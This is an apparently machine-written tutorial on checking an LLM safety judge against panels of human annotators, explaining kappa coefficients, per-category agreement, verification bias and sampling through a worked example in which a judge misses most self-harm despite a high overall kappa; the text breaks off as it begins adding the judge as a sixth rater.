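# Checking an LLM safety judge against several human annotators, harm category by harm category

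## Safety judges, harm categories and kappa

An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt to label or score the outputs of other models. In safety work, the judge reads a chatbot's response, usually with the user's message, and decides whether the response is harmful and what kind of harm it involves. People can do this too, but they are slow and expensive, and a benchmark may need thousands of labels for each chatbot it covers. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has an official set of 12,000 prompts. A group of language models labels the responses, and people rate only a small percentage as a check (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

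A safety judge that sorts responses into harm categories needs a harm taxonomy, which lists the categories, such as violence or self-harm, and a rubric, which defines them and sets the criteria for applying them. The human annotators who check the judge should use the same rubric. AILuminate's taxonomy has 12 categories. Under its rubric, a response may describe suicide and self-harm or give information about them, but it is a violation if it enables, encourages or endorses suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. Encouraging someone to smoke does not violate this rule, because smokers do not smoke in order to harm themselves.

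*Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a dataset for training safety filters, shows a rubric inside a judge's prompt. For each category, the rubric lists what a message "should not" do and what it "can" do. Under violence, for example, a message should not help people plan it but can discuss historical events that involved it. The model must rate the text safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, list the categories it violates.

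Two taxonomies can use the same category name for different things. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares several. The self-harm category in Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse intentional self-harm. OpenAI's moderation model also includes content that only depicts self-harm, and has separate categories for instructions and for a speaker who expresses an intention to self-harm. Microsoft's Azure filter covers language related to physical actions meant to injure or kill oneself. A factual account of someone's suicide attempt would probably count as self-harm under Azure's definition but not Llama Guard's. An accuracy figure for "self-harm" therefore means little without the rubric.

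### Why developers ask several people

A developer who publishes harm rates from a judge has to give readers a reason to trust its labels, usually that they match the labels people give the same responses. Agreement with other judges is a weaker reason. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric raised agreement among LLM judges but did not bring them closer to humans.

One human is not enough either, because the verdict on the judge then depends on which human the developer chose. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had the author and two clinicians label the same 50 chatbot responses as appropriate or not. The author and one clinician agreed on 47 of them, with a kappa (the statistic defined below) of 0.88, but the kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47. One clinician approved 52% of the responses and the other 70%, so a judge that approved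 70% would look well calibrated compared with the second but far too lenient compared with the first.

Expert labels do not remove the difficulty. In the *DICES Dataset* (2023), which collects safety ratings of chatbot conversations from large groups of raters, the experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of examples.

Only part of this disagreement is error. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) trace it to annotators who misunderstand the task, policy wording that is open to interpretation, and different views about what is harmful. They studied 350 DICES conversations, each rated by 123 people, and found that some annotators had marked a conversation unsafe because the *user* wrote something harmful, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. A developer with only one annotator couldn't tell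 this mistake from a mistake by the judge, but with a panel (several annotators who all label the same items), the developer could see that one annotator disagreed with the rest.

### Observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is observed agreement, po, the share of items to which they give the same label. It is misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), Artstein and Poesio discuss a task with two labels, one of which applies to 95% of items. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would match on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

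Safety labels are often lopsided in this way. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges the same responses in English and five other languages. On questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.67% of the time, but its agreement after correcting for chance was 0.09, where 1 is perfect.

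The correction needs an estimate of chance agreement, pe, which is how often the raters would match if they ignored the items and only kept to their usual mix of labels. Kappa is then

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

The numerator is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse. According to Artstein (2017) in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, computational linguists commonly treat values above 0.8 as reliable, though they sometimes accept somewhat lower values.

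Several coefficients share this formula but estimate pe differently. Artstein warns that authors use "kappa" for more than one of them, and recommends that they say which one they mean.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, using each rater's own label frequencies to calculate the agreement expected by chance, pe. If one rater uses a label for 30% of items and the other for 40%, the probability that both use it on the same item by chance is 0.3 × 0.4. The sum of these products over all labels is pe.

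Scott's pi also compares two raters, but it pools their frequencies because it assumes both raters share one distribution of labels. In the example just given, the pooled frequency is 35%, so the probability that both raters choose that label by chance is 0.35². Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa usually differ only slightly. For a case with two labels, these same frequencies and 70% observed agreement, Artstein and Poesio calculate a Cohen's kappa of 0.348 and a Scott's pi of 0.341.

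Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters. It finds the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, then averages those shares across items to get the observed agreement, po. It calculates the agreement expected by chance, pe, from all the raters' pooled labels, so despite its name it is an extension of Scott's pi.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works when some ratings are missing, which is common when each annotator labels only part of a dataset. It also lets the researcher count some disagreements as worse than others. When all disagreements count equally and no ratings are missing, it nearly equals Fleiss's kappa.

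### A judge with a kappa of 0.93

Developers often defend a judge with one aggregate kappa, computed over all categories together, and compare it with the agreement among the annotators. *Chain of Risk* (2026) checked its judges against three annotators on 80 samples. Average kappa between judge and human was 0.71 for models' reasoning traces and 0.74 for their final responses, compared with 0.62 and 0.68 between humans. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used six annotators and reported a kappa of 0.71 between judge and humans and 0.76 between humans. Both papers present these results as support for the judge.

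The comparison gives a fair idea of whether the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but it doesn't show where the disagreements are. Artstein gives a hypothetical example in which two annotators label 200 sentences as information requests, offers or assertions. Their agreement is 0.70 over all 200 sentences, but only 0.06 on the questions alone and 0.19 on the declarative sentences alone. The annotators can tell a question from a statement but have almost no shared idea of what an offer is. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar spread for real judges, with overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 and kappas for single criteria of 0.34 to 1.00.

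In an invented example, five annotators each give one label to 1,000 chatbot responses, choosing among safe, violence, hate, self-harm and harassment. (Real responses can fit two categories. Ghosh and colleagues mention one that endorses violent crime against a certain race, which is both hate and violence. The example allows one label per response to keep the arithmetic short.) The annotators are unanimous on 900 responses. On the other 100, three choose harassment and two choose safe. An LLM judge then labels the same responses.

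| Responses | Annotators' votes | Majority label | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5 safe | safe | safe |
| 150 | 5 violence | violence | violence |
| 100 | 5 hate | hate | hate |
| 10 | 5 self-harm | self-harm | self-harm |
| 40 | 5 self-harm | self-harm | safe |
| 100 | 3 harassment, 2 safe | harassment | harassment |

The five annotators appear to agree well overall. They form ten pairs, and all ten agree on 900 of the 1,000 responses. On each of the 100 contested responses, three annotators chose harassment and two chose safe, so only four pairs agree (three on harassment and one on safe). Observed agreement is therefore (900 × 1 + 100 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.94. Of the 5,000 votes, 64% are safe, 15% violence, 10% hate, 5% self-harm and 6% harassment, so chance agreement is 0.64² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.06² = 0.4482. Fleiss's kappa for the annotators is (0.94 − 0.4482) / (1 −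 0.4482), or 0.89.

Now compare the judge with the majority label, a common choice of reference even though it discards the two dissenting votes on every contested response. The judge matches it on 600 + 150 + 100 + 10 + 100 = 960 responses, which is 96% agreement. The label frequencies for Cohen's kappa are these:

| Label | Majority | Judge | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.3840 |
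| Violence | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Hate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Self-harm | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Harassment | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Sum (pe) | | | 0.4270 |

Cohen's kappa is (0.96 − 0.427) / (1 − 0.427) = 0.533 / 0.573 = 0.93. Scott's pi also rounds to 0.93, so the choice of coefficient makes no difference here. A developer could report this figure in good faith. It is well above the usual bar of 0.8 and also above the humans' 0.89, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the judge's measures agreement with a majority vote, while the humans' is an average over pairs of people.

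Yet this judge misses 80% of self-harm. All five annotators recognised self-harm in 50 responses, and the judge called 40 of those safe. A developer who relied on it would report self-harm in 1% of responses, where the panel found it in 5%. All the judge's errors against the majority label are harmful responses that it called safe. Ghosh and colleagues call the frequency of such errors the false-safe rate, and they designed AILuminate's judges to keep it low. But an overall false-safe rate would also understate how often the judge misses self-harm. The majority label marks 400 responses as harmful and the judge called 40 of them safe, a rate of 10%.

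Kappa stays high because self-harm is rare. Its prevalence, the share of items that belong to the category, is 5%, so missing every self-harm response would lower the judge's observed agreement by only five percentage points. Suppose the judge never used the self-harm label and called all 50 self-harm responses safe. Observed agreement would be 0.95, chance agreement 0.4325, and kappa still 0.91.

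A different judge could also make 40 errors but spread them evenly, passing as safe one in ten responses from each harm category: 15 of violence, 10 of hate, 5 of self-harm and 10 of harassment. Its observed agreement is again 0.96, chance agreement is 0.4245, and kappa is again 0.93. To two decimal places, the aggregate kappa is the same for this judge, which is slightly lenient in every category, as for the earlier one, which misses most self-harm responses. Reducing the labels to safe and unsafe, as many validations do, doesn't distinguish them either. Both judges then have 0.96 observed agreement and 0.528 chance agreement, for a kappa of 0.92.

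The obvious remedy is to compute a separate figure for each category. A developer could compute it among the five annotators, among the annotators with the judge as a sixth rater, or between the judge and the panel as a group, but it is less obvious which of these would reveal the missing self-harm.

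## Collecting ratings that can expose errors in every category

Any figure the developer computes can only show the judge's errors that the ratings capture. In the invented example, five people labelled every response, including the 640 that the judge called safe, which is how the developer found the self-harm that the judge had missed. Few real validations are this thorough, so the errors they reveal depend heavily on how the developer collects the ratings.

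### One label, several labels or separate questions

Choosing one label per response, as the annotators in the running example do, is quick but can understate agreement when a response fits two categories. Suppose two annotators read 100 responses and both see that every one is hate and also harassment. If each must choose one label and picks between the two at random, they will match on about 50 responses. That is no better than chance, so their kappa on these responses is about 0, although they agree completely about the content. The agreement figures for hate and harassment both fall, and the developer may rewrite two definitions that the annotators already understood.

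A forced choice can also make the judge look wrong. If people usually settle such cases as hate and the judge usually settles them as harassment, the judge will seem unable to recognise hate. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared forced choice with "response sets", in which raters mark every answer they find reasonable. They show mathematically that reducing a set to one answer loses information even if the raters never slip, and that forced choices alone cannot reveal whether people and judge settle ties differently. In the published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested 9 commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. (A response set isn't quite a list of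 categories. A rater may mark both "toxic" and "not toxic" because the case is doubtful, whereas someone who ticks hate and harassment means that both are present.)

Letting annotators tick several categories removes the false disagreement. The developer can then treat each category as its own yes/no column, though an overall kappa will need a rule for sets of labels that partly match. But an empty box is ambiguous. An annotator who leaves "hate" blank may have considered it and decided no, or may have ticked "harassment" and moved on without considering "hate". Berlin and Swanda (2026) noticed the second habit among annotators at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*.

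Asking a separate yes/no question for each category, or for each criterion in the rubric, forces the annotator to consider all of them. Reese and colleagues did this in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, which covers chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Their seven questions included whether the reply validated the user's delusion and whether it failed to suggest professional help. Two people each answered all seven for 64 replies (448 answers per person), and the judges received one question at a time. Questions about individual criteria can also show which part of a category a judge gets wrong. For example, AILuminate's self-harm rule covers suicide, self-injury and disordered eating, and a judge might miss only the last, which a single label for the category would not reveal. The developer can still combine the separate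 answers into one category label afterwards.

The drawback of asking one yes/no question for each of the four harm categories is that the running example would need 20,000 answers instead of 5,000. *EUDAIMONIA*, which tests chatbots for behaviour such as flattery and failing to disclose that they are AI, reduces the number of questions by asking only about the requirements that a user's message is likely to make a chatbot violate, on average about three of nine. But the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, also helped to choose those requirements, so the questions would rarely cover a kind of violation that it tends to overlook.

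Asking annotators a separate question about each category is the safest way to find a judge's errors, with a question for each criterion when a category covers several different things. Using a single label is a reasonable way to reduce annotators' work only where categories rarely overlap.

### Who rates, and what they see

Ideally the same people rate every item, so the developer can compare any two annotators, or the judge with each annotator, and notice if one person reads a category differently from everyone else. Large projects often can't arrange this because crowdworkers may stop after a few items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether an LLM can take a human annotator's place. Earlier tests required the same group to label every item, but 11 of the 20 datasets in the paper did not meet this requirement.

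Having different annotators rate different items does little harm if the developer assigns them at random, but it can mislead if the assignment depends on the harm category. If clinicians rate the suspected self-harm and crowdworkers rate the suspected harassment, a gap between the figures for the two categories may come from the annotators rather than the categories. Recording who gave each label at least lets the developer check for this. The record also matters for the statistics because ratings from the same annotator may not be independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) points out that earlier work on how many ratings to collect treated them as independent, although most annotators rate many items.

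Three ratings per item is a sensible minimum, because two annotators who disagree leave no majority. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. With only one rating, the decision to allow or suppress a response differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of items. Omar and colleagues found that panels of three used labels most efficiently in their test and that larger panels brought only modest gains.

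Beyond three ratings per item, researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more ratings or more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons between two models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings on each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. Neither studied errors within categories. Here, 5,000 labels would cover either five ratings on each of 1,000 responses, about 50 of them self-harm, or three ratings on each of 1,667 responses, about 83 of them self-harm. Three ratings per response is better for catching missed self-harm, because the invented annotators all agree on it, but worse for harassment, where they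 split three to two. If a random three of the five annotators rated each contested response, the majority would label about 30 of the 100 safe.

Annotators should also work alone and without seeing the judge's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers that measured how seeing a model's labels affects annotation. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines, choosing from a fixed list of themes. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and some did not. GPT-4's average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones) was 0.47 against the labels of people who saw no suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. People applied one rare theme, "basing decisions on data", to 4 quotes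 without suggestions and 19 with them.

These were crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and experts may resist suggestions better, but the same effect could hide the errors that a category check is meant to find. Suppose the invented annotators had seen the judge's "safe" label beside the 40 missed self-harm responses, and three of the five had accepted it. The majority label would have become safe, and the judge would have matched it on all 1,000 responses. Schroeder and colleagues warn that shared suggestions also raise agreement among annotators, so if all five had accepted the label, the human figures would not have revealed the problem either.

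*Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining hypotheses, uses a protocol worth copying. Its raters worked from the exact prompt that the judge received, and they never saw the judge's labels or each other's. Annotators can discuss hard cases afterwards, as long as the developer keeps their original votes. Labels settled by discussion are a useful reference for the judge, but they can't be used to calculate how well the humans agreed because they don't show who disagreed.

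Giving the annotators and the judge the same prompt matters more for some categories than for others. Berlin and Swanda had one model, GPT-5.4, label 392 conversations under six definitions of each category, ranging from a sentence or two to a document of several hundred lines. Switching definitions changed the label on at most 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, but on between 209 and 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime, because short definitions left open whether that category covered things like copyright infringement. If annotators read the long document and the judge reads the short one, the judge could score well on hate speech and badly on non-violent crime even if it applied its own definition correctly. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot safety in South Asian languages, avoided this by giving its annotators guidelines that mirrored the judge's prompt, including the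 definitions and examples.

### Which responses to rate

Finding the harm a judge missed requires reviewing some of the responses it didn't flag, even though most of them are harmless. In the running example, the judge flagged 10 responses as self-harm, all correctly, so a reviewer who read only those would report no errors in the category. The 40 self-harm responses it missed are among the 640 it called safe. A random sample of 50 of those 640 would include about three misses (50 × 40 / 640 = 3.1).

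Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients who test positive go on to the definitive examination, the test's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) comes out too high. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan is abnormal for 100 of 500 patients. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if these patients are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have the disease, so the scan catches 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

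The same correction works for a judge. If a random 50 of the 640 "safe" responses contain three cases of self-harm, the full set should contain about 38. The judge then caught 10 of about 48, or 21%, close to the true 20%. But the estimate is fragile. If the check had found only one missed case, the estimate would have been 44%. In the biopsy example, going from two missed cases to one raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. If a check finds no missed cases, the corrected sensitivity is 100%, however few items people looked at. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of a human papillomavirus test that reported 100% sensitivity on this basis. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

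A random sample of all the responses needs no correction because it includes each category at its true prevalence, and it can reveal misses as well as false alarms. But it contains few examples of rare categories. At the 5% prevalence of the running example, 200 random responses would include about 10 of self-harm. In the real traffic that Berlin and Swanda sampled, the base rate for harassment was 0.88%, so a developer would need about 5,700 random conversations to get 50 cases.

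Another approach is to select responses using a label that doesn't come from the judge, such as a moderator's report or the type of harm the prompt writer had in mind. This can bring in many of the self-harm responses, however the judge labeled them, but the other source will miss some too. A second language model from the judge's own family is a poor choice because such models share biases, as Berlin and Swanda note. The developer also has to include responses without the label, or the sample will show what the judge misses but not what it wrongly flags.

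Oversampling with weights is usually the best compromise. The developer selects more of the responses that are likely to be positive and a known fraction of the rest at random, then weights each response by the number it represents. In the running example, the panel might read all 10 responses that the judge flagged as self-harm and a random quarter of the 640 it called safe. That makes 170 responses, and the 160 "safe" ones should contain about 10 misses. Without weights, the judge seems to have caught 10 of 20 cases, or 50%. But each response from the random quarter represents four, so the 10 misses count as 40, and the correct rate is 10 of 50, or 20%.

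*Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* used a similar design. The study followed up all 85 children whom the screening classified as at risk but only 92 of the 205 it classified as low risk, then corrected for the unequal follow-up. Berlin and Swanda took 200 suspected positives and 1,000 likely negatives for each category, then reweighted the results to the category's base rate. Developers also need to apply the weights when calculating agreement, since kappa changes with prevalence.

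### Positive cases and sample sizes

A validation set can have many items and still reveal little about the judge's errors in one category. In the formulas in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), sensitivity is calculated only from the items that humans labelled positive, and specificity (the share of negatives that the judge correctly does not flag) only from the rest. In the running example, only 50 of the 1,000 responses can show whether the judge misses self-harm, and adding another 1,000 safe responses would not change that. Berlin and Swanda advise caution with some of their results because they rest on as few as 16 positive cases of harassment, where a single changed verdict moves the sensitivity by about six percentage points.

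Recent validations vary widely in size:

| Study | Items that people rated | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | 64, with seven questions each | 2, both on every item |
| *Chain of Risk* | 80 | 3 |
| Berlin and Swanda | 392 | 4, all on every item |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 | 18, with more than one person on only some items |

*IndicSafe* balanced its large sample across harm categories, languages and chatbots, so each category has a fair number of items. But annotator agreement can be measured only on the items that more than one person labelled. *Chain of Risk* also balanced its sample, but it has only 80 items, so there are few for each type of failure.

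A category check probably needs more than the 100 or so items that Omar and colleagues found often suffice for their test. Their test gives one verdict on a whole task, and they found that tasks with only two labels need more items. A category check reduces every decision to two labels, and 100 random responses from the running example would include only about five involving self-harm.

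## Computing kappa for each category among many raters

A category kappa measures agreement on one category at a time. The developer keeps that category, merges all the others into "everything else", and computes kappa on the two resulting labels. If one annotator calls a response hate and another calls it safe, they still agree on self-harm, since neither chose it. *Methods and formulas for kappa statistics for Attribute Agreement Analysis*, a help page for the statistics program Minitab, describes this method for both Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa. A function by Gamer in the programming language R computes Fleiss's kappa and also prints the kappa for each category if the user sets one option.

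### From votes to a category kappa

With several raters, the calculation uses one number per response: x, the number of the m raters who chose the category. Each of those x raters disagrees with each of the m − x others, so the response has x(m − x) disagreeing pairs. When three of five annotators choose harassment, 3 × 2 = 6 of the ten pairs disagree. When all five choose it, or none do, no pair disagrees. Each response has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so over N responses the share of pairs that disagree is

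observed disagreement = 2 × [sum of x(m − x)] / [N m (m − 1)]

For chance disagreement, let p be the category's share of all the ratings. Two raters who label at random in those proportions disagree when one picks the category and the other doesn't. This can happen in two ways, so its probability is 2p(1 − p). Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, which is only a rearrangement of (po − pe) / (1 − pe). The 2s cancel, leaving

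category kappa = 1 − [sum of x(m − x)] / [N m (m − 1) p (1 − p)]

The lowest possible kappa for m raters is −1/(m − 1), which is −1 for two raters but only −0.25 for five, because five people choosing between two labels can't all disagree with one another.

Fleiss illustrated his kappa in 1971 with diagnoses of 30 psychiatric patients. Six raters assigned each patient to one of five categories. The statistics website AgreeStat reprints some of the counts. All six raters diagnosed patient 1 with neurosis, so that patient adds nothing to any of the sums. For patient 29, five raters chose schizophrenia and one chose depression, which adds 5 × 1 = 5 to the sum for each diagnosis. For patient 3, four chose schizophrenia, one personality disorder and one "other", which adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the sum for schizophrenia and 5 to each of the other two.

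Here N m (m − 1) = 30 × 6 × 5 = 900, so we expect 900 × p(1 − p) disagreeing pairs by chance.

| Diagnosis | Ratings (of 180) | Disagreeing pairs | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 26 | 84 | 111.2 | 0.245 |
| Personality disorder | 26 | 84 | 111.2 | 0.245 |
| Schizophrenia | 30 | 60 | 125.0 | 0.520 |
| Neurosis | 55 | 101 | 191.0 | 0.471 |
| Other | 43 | 71 | 163.6 | 0.566 |
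| Total | 180 | 400 | 702.0 | 0.430 |

For example, kappa is 1 − 60/125 = 0.520 for schizophrenia and 1 − 84/111.2 = 0.245 for depression. The raters used the two diagnoses about equally often, so prevalence explains little of this gap. They seem to have had a much clearer shared idea of schizophrenia than of depression, a difference that the overall kappa of 0.43 does not show.

### Why rare categories barely affect the aggregate

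The aggregate kappa in the table is calculated from the column totals as 1 − 400/702 = 0.430. This works because each disagreement between two raters appears in exactly two rows. If one rater chooses depression and the other schizophrenia, the disagreement counts once under each. Disagreements expected by chance are also counted twice, so the double counting cancels in the ratio. Moons and Vandervieren (2023) prove in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories* that adding up the categories this way always gives Fleiss's overall kappa, provided that each rater picks one label per item.

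It follows that the aggregate kappa is an average of the category kappas, in which each category has a weight of p(1 − p):

aggregate kappa = sum of [p(1 − p) × category kappa] / sum of p(1 − p)

The weight is 0.25 for a category with half the ratings, 0.0475 for one with 5%, and 0.0099 for one with 1%, so a harm with 1% of the ratings counts about one twenty-fifth as much as a label with half of them. In the running example, "safe" has 42% of the total weight among the annotators and self-harm has 9%. Disagreements about self-harm also lower the kappa of the label the other rater chose, but that label is usually "safe", which is so common that a few more disagreements hardly change its kappa.

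Warrens (2014), in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, proves the equivalent result for two raters. Cohen's kappa is a weighted average of the Cohen's kappas for the separate categories, and Scott's pi is a weighted average of its category versions. The overall figure therefore lies between the lowest and highest category values. Warrens thinks this makes it a fair rough summary for someone who wants a single number. But a researcher who wants to understand where raters agree and disagree should report the category coefficients, because doing so "provides substantially more information than reporting only a single number".

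His example compares clinical diagnoses of 223 psychotic patients with diagnoses by research psychiatrists. Overall kappa is 0.432. The category kappas are 0.534 for bipolar disorder, 0.482 for depression, 0.457 for schizophrenia and 0.312 for "other". The "other" category lowers the average most because it has the lowest kappa and is the most common.

Warrens also invents a table in which two sets of diagnoses sort 174 patients into types A, B and C. The three category kappas and the overall kappa are all 0.356, so the overall kappa looks like a perfect summary. But the second set uses type A twice as often as the first (36 patients against 18) and type C half as often (18 against 36). If the first set came from people and the second from a judge, the judge would be raising false alarms about A and missing cases of C, yet both categories would have the same kappa. Category kappa doesn't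 show the direction of disagreements, so a developer who finds a low one still has to check which way the judge errs.

### The five annotators without the judge

A human-only category kappa leaves the judge out and measures agreement among the annotators. In the running example N m (m − 1) is 1,000 × 5 × 4 = 20,000. Each of the 100 contested responses, which split three to two between harassment and safe, has six disagreeing pairs. That makes 600 in all, and they count under both labels:

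harassment: 1 − 600 / (20,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) = 1 − 600 / 1,128 = 0.468

safe: 1 − 600 / (20,000 × 0.64 × 0.36) = 1 − 600 / 4,608 = 0.870

Violence, hate and self-harm have no disagreeing pairs, so their kappas are 1. The weighted average is

(0.2304 × 0.870 + 0.1275 × 1 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.0475 × 1 + 0.0564 × 0.468) / 0.5518 = 0.891

This is the same aggregate that the pair counts gave earlier, but the developer now knows that all the disagreement involves harassment and can read the contested responses or rewrite the definition.

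The same 600 disagreements produce both the kappa of 0.870 for "safe" and the kappa of 0.468 for "harassment". The annotators understand "safe" no better than "harassment" on these responses. The kappas differ because "safe" is much more common, which makes the disagreement expected by chance about four times as high. The kappa for "safe" is also the kappa for the plain safe/unsafe decision, since that decision merges all the harm categories into one. A validation that reported only that decision would show 0.87 and leave out the annotators' split over harassment.

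### Several labels per response

If annotators may tick several boxes, the votes on a response no longer add up to m, and Fleiss's overall kappa does not apply. The category kappas still do, because each box is its own yes/no column. The later version of the work by Moons and Vandervieren, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025), combines them into one figure. It takes the observed agreement po and chance agreement pe for each category, and divides one total by another:

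kappa = [sum of (po − pe)] / [sum of (1 − pe)]

When every rater ticks exactly one box, this is Fleiss's kappa.

Suppose all five annotators in the running example think that the 100 hate responses are harassment as well, and can now tick both. There are still 600 disagreeing pairs for harassment, but the category now includes 100 responses on which everyone agrees. Its share of the 5,000 possible ticks rises from 6% to 16%, and its kappa rises from 0.468 to 1 − 600 / (20,000 × 0.16 × 0.84) = 0.777. Over the four harm boxes together, kappa is 1 − 600 / 7,988 = 0.925. (There is no box for "safe". Annotators mark a response safe by ticking nothing.)

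This kappa counts two empty boxes as agreement just as much as two ticked ones, and Moons and Vandervieren ask users to consider whether that suits their data. An older method, proportional overlap, counts only ticks. It divides the number of boxes that both raters ticked by the number that at least one ticked, so it is undefined when neither ticked anything. In an example where three teachers ticked feedback items for mathematics exams, two of them ticked nothing for one student, and the method could not count their agreement. The problem would be far worse with safety data, because most responses are safe. In the running example, proportional overlap would leave out the 600 responses that all five annotators consider harmless.

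Counting empty boxes as agreement therefore seems right for harm categories, unless annotators tick the first harm they notice and move on. The formula would then also count boxes they never considered as agreement.

When raters can give several labels, the overall kappa can hide differences between categories just as much as it does with single labels. Moons and Vandervieren reanalyse 27 child psychiatric cases, in which three or four psychiatrists per case each gave up to three diagnoses from 20 categories. Overall kappa is 0.375. The kappa for mental retardation, as the diagnostic manual then called it, is 1, while the kappa for anxiety disorders of childhood or adolescence is 0.197. Only one psychiatrist diagnosed an eating disorder, in one case. Pairs of psychiatrists agreed about that category 97.2% of the time because neither chose it, yet its kappa is −0.264. Moons and Vandervieren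 advise users always to calculate and check the kappa for each category.

Developers can weight each category by its importance, w, by multiplying its terms in both sums by w. This could partly make up for the small influence of a rare but serious harm. The resulting kappa is an average of the category kappas, each weighted by w × (1 − pe), where 1 − pe equals 2p(1 − p). A footnote in the 2023 version states that it is not a weighted average, which is true only if w is the only weight. For a category with 1% of the ticks to have as much influence as one with 50%, the developer would have to give it a w about 25 times as large.

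If a validation set contains only self-harm responses and every annotator ticks self-harm on all of them, chance agreement is 1 and the category kappa is 0 divided by 0. The category then adds nothing to the overall figure, even though agreement on it is complete. In an example from Moons and Vandervieren, all four raters always tick two of the three categories and split two to two on the third. Overall kappa is −0.333, the same as if nobody had ever ticked the first two. Moons and Vandervieren suggest setting pe to 0 for a category that everyone always ticks, which raises the figure to 0.733. For a safety judge, it would be better to add responses that are not self-harm, which the validation set needs anyway.

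### When some ratings are missing

Fleiss's formula needs the same number of ratings for every response. Gamer's function drops every response that any annotator left unrated, which can discard most of the data if each annotator labelled only part of the set.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the incomplete responses too. For one category, let n1 be the number of ratings inside it, n0 the number outside it, and n their sum. Then

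category alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × [sum of x(m − x) / (m − 1)] / (n1 × n0)

where m is the number of ratings for each response and can vary. A response with only one rating drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. With no gaps, alpha hardly differs from Fleiss's kappa. For depression in the 1971 data it is 0.249 instead of 0.245, and for harassment among the five annotators both are 0.468. The aggregate alpha is again an average of the category alphas with weights proportional to p(1 − p), so rare categories have no more influence on it than on kappa.

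The kappa by Moons and Vandervieren also allows missing ratings, but it gives more weight than alpha does to responses with many ratings. It counts every pair of raters equally, so a response with five ratings (ten pairs) has ten times the weight of a response with two (one pair). Alpha weights responses by their number of ratings, so the same response would have only 2.5 times the weight. The choice could matter when a developer calls in extra annotators to settle disputes, because the disputed responses then have the most ratings and lower this kappa more than they lower alpha.

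Neither method can correct for missing ratings when the gaps depend on what the annotators would have said. In the 2023 version, Moons and Vandervieren note that their formulas assume the ratings are missing completely at random. Suppose that on 50 of the 100 contested responses, the two annotators who would have chosen "safe" skipped the item. The remaining three all chose harassment, so those responses now look unanimous. For harassment, both alpha and Moons and Vandervieren's kappa rise from 0.468 to 0.73, although nobody's opinion has changed. Dropping the 50 incomplete responses gives 0.48, which happens to be much closer to the original value. Before choosing a formula, a developer should find out whether people skipped items because they were unsure.

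### Adding the judge as a sixth rater

If we add the judge as a sixth rater and recompute the category kappas, we get pooled category kappas. N m (m − 1) is then 1,000 × 6 × 5 = 30,000.

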